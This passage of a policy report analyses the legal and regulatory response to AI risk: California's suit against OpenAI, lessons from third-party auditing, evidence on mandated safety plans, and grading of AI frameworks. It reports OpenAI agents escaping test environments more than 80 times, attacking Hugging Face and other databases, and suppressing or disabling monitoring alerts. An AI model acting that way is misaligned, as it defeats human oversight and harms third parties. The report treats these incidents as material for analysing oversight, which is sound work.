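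The complaint's caption and opening paragraphs don't mention SB 53, and press accounts of the suit don't mention a claim under it. Bonta could still invoke it, because a business that breaks almost any other law commits an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but his main argument doesn't depend on it.

Bonta claims OpenAI developed its models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". He also claims it misled people by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments when it had "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The first claim is about adequacy and the second is about compliance, but much of the same evidence supports both.

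| What the state alleges | Bearing on adequacy | Bearing on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment | The containment was too weak for the models inside it | OpenAI had described its test environments as secure |
| It ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks | The monitoring didn't make anyone stop the test | OpenAI had promised constant oversight |
| It lost control of agents more than 80 times | The weakness kept coming back | The public had heard of only 27 incidents |

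OpenAI has fewer defenses because the state makes both claims. If OpenAI shows that it followed its policies, the state can argue that the policies were too weak. If it shows that its safeguards were as good as any other developer's, the state can argue that it had promised better ones. In the refinery case, OSHA left BP such a defense by never accusing it of exceeding its own limit.

Vague promises leave a developer less exposed to the claim about honesty, as they do under SB 53, but the nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. California courts ask whether the interference with the public's rights is substantial and whether its harm outweighs the social value of the conduct, and they would apply the same test to a developer with a thin framework or none.

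Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own publications. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) recounts the company's October report that agents it used in-house could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This disclosure was useful, but other developers may hesitate to publish similar findings now that one has been used in a complaint.

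### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists steps it has taken since July, including publishing a technical report and an independent one, notifying the affected organisations and strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI also says it will keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

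It is a weak defence that other developers have the same problem, as it was for the tugboat owners without radios. The defence would be stronger if nobody knew how to contain such agents, because the state would then struggle to say what OpenAI should have done. But OpenAI said in August that it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring, which sound like measures it could have taken in June. Bonta may not be able to use them to prove fault, though, because California generally bars evidence of later repairs for that purpose, so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

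The nuisance claim is probably the riskier of the two for the state. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for home use knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected a similar claim by local governments against opioid manufacturers. Lead paint was in a huge number of homes, while the known break-ins had far fewer victims. Bonta responds that OpenAI's agents also attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health records, and that anything connected to the internet could be next.

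### What a judge could order

The state wants $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If the judge instead counted misleading statements to 100,000 Californian customers, it would be $500 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at only $1,250 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to pay back money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

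The judge's orders to OpenAI matter more for safety than the money, and they are harder to get right. A company has to be able to tell what would break a court order. In *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" data security programme without defining "reasonable". California's courts don't have to follow that decision, but they also insist on clear orders, so an order to "maintain adequate safeguards" would be open to challenge. An order to test hacking abilities only on machines with no route to the internet would be clear, but it might rule out a safer method invented later.

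Unlike FSIS, a judge has no technical staff to help choose the wording. The judge hears experts hired by the two sides and can appoint a neutral one. The two sides could also settle and agree on an outside monitor who updates the requirements as methods change. That might work well, but the monitor would in effect be a small regulator for OpenAI alone, and competitors would not have to follow the monitor's rules.

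Nuisance law doesn't require the state to wait for a disaster, since the point of abatement is to remove a danger, but evidence is hard to get. Before July, Bonta could read OpenAI's assurances about secure test environments but had little way to verify them. He learned about the 80 incidents because one of them had harmed another company, Hugging Face, which said so publicly. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If SB 53 had required OpenAI to report each escape, Bonta might have had a case before Hugging Face was harmed.

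### A suit against five developers

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, have asked a San Francisco court to go much further than Bonta does. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed on their behalf and also from November 2026, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. While Bonta objects to how OpenAI ran its tests, the nonprofits argue that all five companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm because no reliable method of controlling their systems exists. If they are right, none of the companies could write an adequate framework today, even in good faith.

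As evidence, the nonprofits list incidents such as a false report that an AI system sent to the Philadelphia police, and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. They also quote the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. In a filing for investors, Anthropic said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Companies that sell shares must tell investors about serious risks, so some of this evidence will keep appearing even if lawyers advise chief executives to stop giving interviews.

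The nonprofits want an injunction, a court order that would change what the companies do. They can't collect civil penalties, which the Unfair Competition Law reserves for public prosecutors. They also have to show they lost money or property themselves. That used to be a serious obstacle for campaign groups, but in 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert resources to respond to a business practice.

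A larger obstacle is that California judges can decline a case under this law if deciding it would require complex policy choices that belong to legislators or a regulator. The developers can argue that this is such a case, since the legislature considered AI risk in 2025 and chose to require frameworks and disclosure. The nonprofits can reply that SB 53 left developers' other legal duties in place, but they would still have to tell the judge what to order. Bonta can point to a test environment that failed in a particular month and ask for a better one. If the nonprofits are right that nobody knows how to control these systems, a better test environment would not be enough. The judge would then have to consider stopping the work of five companies based on expert testimony about harm that mostly has not happened yet.

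## Outside auditors and who pays them

An outside auditor with access to OpenAI's test logs might have learned about the company's escaping agents before California's Attorney General did. Whether the auditor would have told anyone depends on what OpenAI had hired it to check and what it stood to lose by reporting bad news.

### Three jobs for an auditor

Suppose a framework promises that staff will set each new model 200 hacking tasks in an isolated environment, and that the company won't release a model that solves more than 20 of them. The company could hire an auditor to do any of these jobs:

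- Check that the company follows the framework. The auditor reads the logs to see whether staff set all 200 tasks and whether the results came in before the release.
- Judge whether the framework is adequate. The auditor asks whether the tasks are hard enough to reveal a dangerous model, why the limit is 20, and whether the environment is really isolated.
- Test whether the model is safe. The auditor attacks the model directly and may never open the framework.

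Whether a model is safe and whether its developer's framework is adequate can have different answers, since a weak model can be safe even if the framework is terrible. A careful accountant could do much of the work of checking whether a developer follows its framework, but judging whether the framework is adequate takes someone who could have written a better one.

Legislators have mostly asked auditors to check compliance. Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. As DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains, from 1 January 2028 each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on frameworks. The audit doesn't cover a model's abilities or the adequacy of its safeguards, according to the NYU Stern Center for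 Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The audit clause that California's legislators dropped from SB 53 had the same limit. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as a check on whether developers complied with "their own safety protocols".

Auditors can report a breach more easily than they can call a framework inadequate, because a breach can be checked against a sentence in the framework, while there is no accepted standard for adequacy. But a compliance audit is only as demanding as the framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes a typical commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find a company in breach of.

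Stricter legal requirements for frameworks can broaden an audit without any change to the audit clause. If Illinois adopted the "appropriately reduce" test that New York dropped, an auditor checking compliance with the section on frameworks would also have to judge whether the framework is adequate.

### High scores before two outbreaks

Food companies have used outside auditors for decades, largely because supermarkets and manufacturers demand certificates from their suppliers. The supplier usually chooses and pays the auditor.

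In March 2008 the audit firm AIB International gave a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Blakely, Georgia, its top rating, "superior". That autumn, a *Salmonella* outbreak began from the plant's peanut butter and peanut paste, which sickened at least 714 people and killed nine. The company's own tests had found *Salmonella* about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008, and it had shipped some of the products anyway, so an honest auditor could have missed a lot. But The New York Times reported that AIB's auditor was an expert in fresh produce who didn't know that peanuts were prone to *Salmonella*.

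Nestlé sent its own auditors to two Peanut Corporation plants, in 2002 and 2006, to protect itself from a bad supplier, and refused to buy from either. Kellogg relied on an AIB audit that Peanut Corporation had paid for to get a certificate that would help it sell peanuts. Kellogg later put the cost of its recall at about $70 million.

On 25 July 2011 an auditor working for Primus Labs gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, 96 points out of 100 and another "superior" rating. Within about a week, the first victims of a *Listeria* outbreak fell ill. The farm's cantaloupes infected 147 people, of whom 33 died. Jensen had recently replaced its washing equipment with a second-hand machine built for potatoes, and it washed the melons in water without any disinfectant. The auditor noted this on the front page of the report but took off no points. Food and Drug Administration guidance recommended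 disinfectant, but it wasn't binding, and the audit didn't require farms to follow it.

A score out of 100 is a poor way to report a fault like this. If an audit has 100 items worth one point each, a farm that washes its melons in untreated water and does everything else well gets 99. A buyer comparing suppliers would probably never read the front page.

Better training might have helped in Georgia, where the auditor missed the hazard, but the Colorado auditor saw the problem, so that farm needed a stricter standard. Neither case proves that the fee influenced the auditor. Auditors also visit thousands of plants a year, so two disasters can't show how often audits are wrong. To find that out, someone has to measure the same thing again after the auditor has left.

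### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat.

Gujarat's rules already included safeguards. The state's pollution regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants chose and paid their own auditors. Travelling to a plant and analysing its samples cost about 26,000 rupees (roughly $520) before wages, yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for the whole audit, so some auditors were probably inventing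 their readings.

The researchers left about half the plants under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits are called back-checks.
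4. In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also did back-checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
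| Soot readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot readings that engineers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old system seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking too good. The reform cut false reports by about 80%, but 39% is still well above 14%, so some auditors kept filing them.

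The plants also polluted less, because they expected the regulator to act on honest audits. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

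Many of the same audit firms worked in both groups, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed system. So the reform changed auditors' incentives and didn't just attract better auditors. An auditor known for strictness would lose clients under the old system, whereas the new one gave an auditor who made up readings at ten plants a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of having engineers check at least one of them.

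The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the reformed audit system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited whom.

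### The EPA's audit rule

According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of public programmes, the findings also informed the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA has since changed its position more than once on outside audits at chemical sites. Sites covered by its main accident prevention rules must audit their own compliance every three years.

- In January 2017 the EPA required an outside auditor after any reportable accident.
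- In December 2019 it repealed the requirement.
- In March 2024 it brought the requirement back, and some states and industry groups challenged the new rule, as Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again* (2026) notes.
- In February 2026 it proposed to repeal or narrow the requirement again.

Each reversal followed a change of president. In August 2026, lawyers at Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The 2017 version gave sites until 2021 to comply, and the 2024 version gives them until May 2027. The EPA has therefore adopted the requirement twice but has not yet made any site hire an auditor under it.

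The EPA's main argument in its February proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), is that it lacks data on whether outside audits improve compliance, whether enough auditors exist, and what makes an auditor independent. The agency is right that the Gujarat trial doesn't settle the question, since it compared two kinds of outside audit rather than outside audits with self-audits. But the argument is weakened because the EPA can't get the data if it keeps repealing the requirement before it takes effect.

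The EPA also says it can't predict which sites will have a second accident, but its figures suggest that a site that has had one is five or six times as likely as a typical site to have an accident in the following decade. Of 801 sites that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 35% had another within ten years. From 2014 to 2023, 757 of the roughly 12,000 sites in the programme, or about 6%, had at least one accident. The comparison is rough because sites enter and leave the programme, but it is a decent reason to send in an auditor after one accident.

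The alternative to outright repeal is to require outside audits only at sites that have two accidents in five years, collect the results, and let the rule expire after ten years. Fewer than 177 sites would have met the accident threshold in the last decade. The EPA would learn more if it required audits at half of the eligible sites, chosen by lottery, and compared them with the rest. Without a comparison group, it could easily collect audit reports for ten years and still not know whether the audits prevented accidents.

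Even the 2024 version lets the site choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's old system did. It bars auditors from taking a job with the site's owner for two years afterwards, but the EPA now proposes to drop that too. But in 2016 the EPA wanted outside auditors to help determine whether a site's procedures "are adequate and being followed", which is a broader purpose than most legislators have in mind for AI.

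### Who will audit AI developers?

On 3 December 2026 the White House's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, agreed deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance.

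The commitments are voluntary, and they neither set a deadline for the auditors to finish nor specify what they must check. Companies will hire the auditors a month before the internal standards are due, so an auditor who starts in January may have little to audit against. A conscientious auditor could use that month to help set the standards, but would then be judging work they had helped to do.

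The Illinois law is firmer, requiring that the auditor have relevant experience and access to all necessary materials. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power. According to the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor also can't have a financial interest in the developer. The audit fee presumably doesn't count as a financial interest, since that would disqualify every paid auditor.

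The developer then decides what to redact before sending the report to the state. It may remove trade secrets and anything that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to keep the full version, but DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles officials to see it. The Attorney General might therefore never read the most serious findings in an honest auditor's report. In Gujarat, auditors' reports went to the regulator, which is partly why the plants cared about them.

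California has no audit requirement, but legislators there have tried to improve the auditors. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Senate Bill 813 would set up a commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. Virginia is studying a system of independent verifiers, and some of the federal bills would also rely on such verifiers. Standards would help with auditors like the one in Georgia who didn't know about peanuts. But Gujarat also certified its auditors, and 29% of their readings were still false passes.

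Europe's external evaluators have the different job of testing the models. Under the Code of Practice, developers have to appoint qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report published by the European Commission's AI Office in October 2026, describes how the office might score these evaluators. They would be scored on their skills and their freedom from the developer's financial, managerial and operational influence. If the AI Office gave less weight to tests by low-scoring evaluators, developers would have a reason to choose independent ones, which would partly replace random assignment.

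| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who repeats the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the trial | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely |
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings |
| EPA's 2024 rule | The site | The site | Nobody routinely |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer | Nobody routinely |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Nobody, under the listed commitments |
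| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Usually the developer | The AI Office, if it uses its power to test models |

Most of the AI arrangements resemble the system that failed in Gujarat. American AI auditors may be more honest than Gujarat's were, since the big firms have reputations to protect. But an auditor can please a client without forging anything, as when Jensen's auditor recorded the truth and still gave the farm a score of 96.

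### The dispute over METR

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for access, and it accepted OpenAI's limits on the Hugging Face investigation.

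Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

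Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has to control who shares its secrets, and a researcher can break a sensible rule for a good reason. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees elsewhere in the company now have a reason to say less to evaluators.

A written agreement would protect both sides. It could list the topics that staff may discuss with the evaluator without asking a manager, require the evaluator to keep those discussions confidential, and give someone outside the company the power to settle disputes. Starting in 2028, Illinois will come close to this by guaranteeing its auditors access and binding them to the developer's security rules.

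### Copying Gujarat

An AI regulator could copy the trial fairly directly. It would charge each large developer a fee, pool the money, choose auditors at random from a list of qualified firms without conflicts of interest, and have someone else repeat part of the auditors' work. If a yearly audit cost $3 million, that would be less than 0.6% of revenue for any developer with annual revenue above $500 million, and auditing six developers would cost $18 million a year.

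Back-checks would work better here if they repeated a fifth of the tests in every audit. Gujarat could check a fifth of the readings because each auditor produced many. With only six developers, checking a fifth of the audits would mean checking about one a year, and an auditor with a single client would have an 80% chance of not being checked.

Finding auditors is harder. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms to draw on, but few organisations can competently test a frontier model, and some of those want work from the developers they would audit. A lottery could also send a biology specialist to audit a company's defences against hackers. The regulator could run a separate lottery for each subject, but with only two or three auditors in each, the developer would soon know them all.

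The people who repeat the work also need to be independent. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre would be an obvious choice, but its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the White House also negotiates voluntary accords with the developers, it has some interest in hearing that those accords are going well.

Gujarat's method also works best on things that two people can measure and compare. Engineers can repeat a soot reading, and a second laboratory can rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model. But two experts can honestly disagree about whether the test was hard enough, so a regulator couldn't fairly cut one's pay for inaccuracy. The regulator could still have two auditors review each framework separately and report every fault they find. If each had a 70% chance of spotting a particular weakness,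 and their chances were independent, both would miss it only 9% of the time. An official would then have to decide which faults were serious enough to justify rejecting the framework.

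## Whether required plans have reduced harm

When an official rejects a weak safety plan, the company has to spend money on a better one. That spending is worthwhile only if better plans prevent harm, which researchers have found hard to establish. The best evidence comes from pollution, because it happens often enough to measure and only some American states passed laws requiring plans to reduce it.

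### Meat and poultry after 1996

In 1996, FSIS issued a rule requiring meat and poultry plants to adopt HACCP plans. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, the rule reduced the number of Americans who caught *Salmonella* from chicken by 190,000 a year between 1996 and 2000, but had little further effect. *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (Food Safety News, 2012) instead gives 190,000 as the total for the late 1990s. According to the article, earlier studies had found that *Salmonella* in broiler chickens fell by more than half, and researchers then compared food-poisoning data from before and after the rule to see whether fewer people had fallen ill.

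This is encouraging, but the rule covered the whole country, so there were no exempt plants for comparison. Even the largest plants had until January 1998 to comply, so some of the fall since 1996 may have come before any plant needed a plan. The rule also set limits on *Salmonella* in the finished product, such as the one Supreme Beef failed to meet. If a plant cleaned up to meet those limits, its customers would be healthier even if its hazard analysis was useless.

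Customers were also pushing plants to improve. The USDA Economic Research Service found that from 1996 to 2000 the industry made $570 million in long-term investments to comply with the rule and spent another $360 million, nearly 40% of the total, on food safety investments that the rule didn't require. *The Interplay of Regulation and Marketing Incentives in Providing Food Safety* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009) attributes the safety of American meat to both regulation and managers' own decisions.

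National illness figures don't separate these causes either. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks laboratory-confirmed infections in ten states. The table uses CDC estimates from CIDRAP's *CDC sees decline in most foodborne illnesses* to compare 2005 with 1996–1998. It also lists how people commonly catch each infection.

| Infection | Change by 2005 | Common sources |
|---|---|---|
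| *Yersinia* | −49% | Pork |
| *Shigella* | −43% | Other people, and food that they have handled |
| *Listeria* | −32% | Ready-to-eat meat, soft cheese |
| *Campylobacter* | −30% | Poultry, raw milk |
| *E. coli* O157 | −29% | Beef, leafy vegetables |
| *Salmonella* | −9% | Poultry, eggs, vegetables and many others |
| *Vibrio* | +41% | Raw shellfish |

*Shigella* fell by 43% although meat plants have little to do with it, so something else was clearly reducing infections as well. *Salmonella*, the bacterium the meat rule limited by name, fell by only 9%. The rule could still have worked, because infections from eggs or vegetables may have hidden some of the improvement in chicken. The size of the fall also depends on the years compared. CDC's *Foodborne Illnesses Continue Downward Trend* put the fall in *E. coli* O157 at 42% between 1996 and 2004, compared with 29% in the table.

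The CDC was cautious from the start about what had caused the decline. In a statement carried by AVMA's *FoodNet reports decline in some foodborne disease* (2000), it wrote that illnesses had fallen "concurrently" with several prevention efforts, including changes in meat plants, new requirements for restaurants, and better practices on farms that grow produce or keep hens.

For seafood, there is almost no good evidence on outcomes. The rise in *Vibrio* infections since the FDA's HACCP rule took effect in December 1997 is weak evidence against the rule, because people catch *Vibrio* mostly from raw oysters, and the bacterium multiplies in warm seawater regardless of a processor's plan. The CDC's figures also count only infections, so they would not show any reduction in histamine poisoning, one of the main hazards the rule addresses.

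### State laws on pollution planning

During the 1990s, 14 states began requiring factories to plan how they would use or release fewer toxic chemicals. The other states provided a comparison group, which the meat studies lacked. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at factories that had to plan with changes at factories that didn't, using data on just over 31,000 factories nationwide.

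Suppose that plants in states that require plans cut their average releases from 200,000 pounds to 120,000, while similar plants elsewhere cut theirs from 200,000 to 180,000. A before-and-after study would attribute the whole 80,000-pound drop to the law. Comparing the two groups subtracts the 20,000-pound drop that happened without a law, which leaves 60,000 pounds.

Those figures are invented, but the real difference was of that size. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, reports that plants under the planning laws reduced their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) more than comparable plants. Bennear also found that they were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste in the first place. This is the best evidence that requiring firms to plan can change what they do.

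Other research also suggests a reduction, but one that varies in size. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and estimated that state pollution-prevention programmes cut releases by 11–15%. A related paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, estimated a cut of 24% in states that adopted programmes early and 5% in those that adopted them late. Perhaps the early states had keener officials, or factories with more waste that was cheap to eliminate. In either case, it would be risky to expect the same result from a law elsewhere.

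The gains also seem to fade. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a 2018 review by an expert committee, warns that the effect of planning rules may be hard to sustain, citing Bennear's study among others. Once managers have fixed the easy problems, some treat the yearly plan as paperwork. The meat rule's early success and lack of further effect would fit this pattern.

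A bigger worry about the pollution studies is that factories report their own releases, so a plant could appear to improve by changing how it estimates them. A pound of one chemical can also be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so a fall in the total weight released doesn't guarantee a similar fall in harm.

Still, a comparison group is a great advantage. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary programme that the EPA launched with the metal-finishing industry in 1998. About 300 firms joined, and their environmental record was better than in 1992. But Jason Scott Johnston found that many of the improvements had happened before the programme began.

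### Counting chemical accidents

The EPA's figures on chemical accidents have no such comparison group, and people disagree about the trend. In a comment to the agency, Earthjustice (2021), an environmental law group, counted more than 142 incidents a year over the previous decade at sites that must file risk management plans, and saw no demonstrated decline. Petitioners had earlier accused the EPA of exaggerating the yearly decline by using old data and undercounting accidents, according to the agency's reply (EPA, 2020).

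The EPA's own assessment of the evidence has changed with the administration. Under President Biden, its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* called the existing rules effective but argued for stricter ones because major accidents continued. Under President Trump, an EPA spokesperson said releases had "unequivocally declined significantly" between 2014 and 2023, and that the stricter rules were therefore unnecessary. Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* quotes a critic who says the Biden administration drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, and that the EPA can't show that companies' plans caused any decline.

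With 142 accidents a year, chance alone would typically move the count up or down by about 12, so a rise or fall of 10% from one year to the next is weak evidence of a real change in risk. A lasting fall of a third would be obvious, but it could have causes other than better plans, such as a shift to safer chemicals or a drop in production.

Sites can also avoid the rules altogether. The National Academies describe a study of risk management plans in which some smaller firms stored chemicals elsewhere, sometimes in unsafe conditions, to stay below the threshold for regulation. An accident at the second location might never enter the EPA's data, so the official count could fall while the danger rose. Moving chemicals this way would also distort a comparison between sites just above and just below the threshold.

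Nobody appears to have published a convincing comparison of covered and uncovered chemical sites. The EPA collects accident histories only from sites that file plans. OSHA's process safety rule is even harder to evaluate, because it dates from 1992 and those histories go back only to the mid-1990s. The National Academies committee's *Summary Assessment* concludes that systematic research is lacking on which types of regulation work and under what conditions.

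### Do better plans lead to fewer accidents?

Even a perfect study comparing sites that must write plans with sites that don't would only show whether the requirement helps. A regulator who can reject plans also needs to know whether plans that officials rate highly lead to fewer accidents, and whether stricter review improves the plans. There is very little direct evidence on either point.

The closest evidence on ratings is mixed. PoultryMed's *Food Safety Certifications in Poultry* (2026) summarises a government study which found that poultry plants with private food safety certificates had significantly lower rates of *Salmonella*, but not consistently lower rates of *Campylobacter*. According to Jotwell, the EPA's former Performance Track scheme rewarded companies that the agency considered well managed, but the agency could not show that they had better environmental results than others.

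A correlation between good plans and good results also might not mean that the plans caused the results. Robert Kagan studied paper mills in four countries and found that mills whose managers were committed to environmental protection polluted less. Such managers probably also write better plans. If their commitment is what prevents accidents, an official who forces a reluctant company to rewrite its plan may improve the plan without reducing accidents.

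Most of the evidence on stricter review of plans comes from studies of related questions. In the Gujarat trial, for example, the auditors measured emissions and didn't judge plans. Ollinger and Lim found that when FSIS changed its *Salmonella* standards for chicken in 2011, contamination fell in only one subgroup of plants, although the gap between the best and worst plants narrowed sharply.

The difference in offshore oil deaths between Britain and the United States is weak evidence that required plans reduce harm. Britain makes operators get a safety case accepted before they start work, and the United States does not. The National Academies report an average of about 0.7 deaths a year in British waters from 2007 to 2015, and nearly 4 in American waters from 2009 to 2016. But the American figure includes helicopter crashes and the British one doesn't, and the United States has many more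 platforms. The 11 deaths on Deepwater Horizon also make up about a third of the American total, so one accident can greatly change the comparison.

The EPA could test whether ratings of risk management plans predict accidents by having reviewers score a sample of plans without knowing the sites' accident records. If 6% of sites with weak plans and 3% of sites with strong ones went on to have an accident within ten years, the EPA would need about 750 sites in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It has roughly 12,000 sites to choose from. To rule out the effect of good managers, it could choose at random which sites got a stricter review.

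### Ten firms and one disaster a century

A study like that can't work for AI catastrophes, because there are too few developers and there will hopefully be too few catastrophes. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any given year, and good frameworks would halve that chance. Together, the ten would cause one disaster every 100 years on average without the frameworks and one every 200 years with them.

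Ten years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the frameworks work. The chance of a clean decade is

- without the frameworks: 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90.5%
- with the frameworks: 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95.1%.

Suppose someone initially thinks the frameworks are equally likely to halve the risk or to do nothing. After a decade without an incident, that person would be only about 51% confident that the frameworks halve the risk.

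How long would it take to be reasonably sure? Researchers usually want a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed. If no disasters happen at all, they reach that point after *t* years, where

0.999^(10*t*) = 0.05, so *t* ≈ 299 years.

But even if the risk were halved, there would be only a 22% chance of going 299 years without a disaster. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the researchers would have to wait about 1,940 years. In that time they would expect about 19 disasters at the old risk and 10 at the new one. They would conclude that the risk had fallen if they counted 12 or fewer.

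This assumes that they know the old risk exactly and that it would otherwise have stayed the same, but nobody knows the old risk, and new models change it every few months. Leading developers also had frameworks before any law required them, so a study of SB 53 would have to detect only the law's additional effect, which may be much smaller than a halving.

The same test takes much less time when there are more firms. If 12,000 chemical sites each had the same 1 in 1,000 yearly risk, they would cause about 12 disasters a year, and the test would take less than two years.

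A single disaster would be stronger evidence than a clean decade, but still far from decisive. If one happened in the first ten years, the same observer's confidence that the frameworks halve the risk would fall from 50% to about 34%. Politicians would probably react more strongly. American and Canadian pipeline regulators told the National Academies that after a major accident they may struggle to justify planning rules to legislators and the public, who may demand more detailed rules instead.

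The committee's main suggestion is to track events that might lead to a disaster, such as near misses. For AI, these could include agents escaping from test environments. If developers had 80 escapes a year and better containment halved the number, the test described above would need only about three months of data.

However, easily counted events aren't always the ones that lead to disasters, as OSHA's reliance on injury rates showed. Developers might also report fewer escapes when the actual number hasn't fallen. If officials had used OpenAI's private count of more than 80 one year and its public count of 27 the next, they would have seen a drop of about two-thirds with no improvement in safety.

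## Applying the tests to published AI frameworks

Several groups have graded the framework documents, since no one can wait for enough AI disasters to learn which frameworks prevent them. An official could use these groups' methods, but would then have to deal with the disagreements among them.

### How graders score a framework

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria when only four companies had published a framework. Two concern whether the framework would work if the company followed it: how likely it is to keep risks acceptable, and whether it allows for uncertainty. Three concern whether the company will follow it: how hard the promises are to keep, how likely the company is to keep them, and whether the staff responsible have enough power. The other two concern whether outsiders can understand the framework and whether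 they examine it.

The scheme therefore separates adequacy from compliance. A company also can't earn a good grade for adequacy just by matching its competitors. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal framework might stop a developer from training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that the model is safe.

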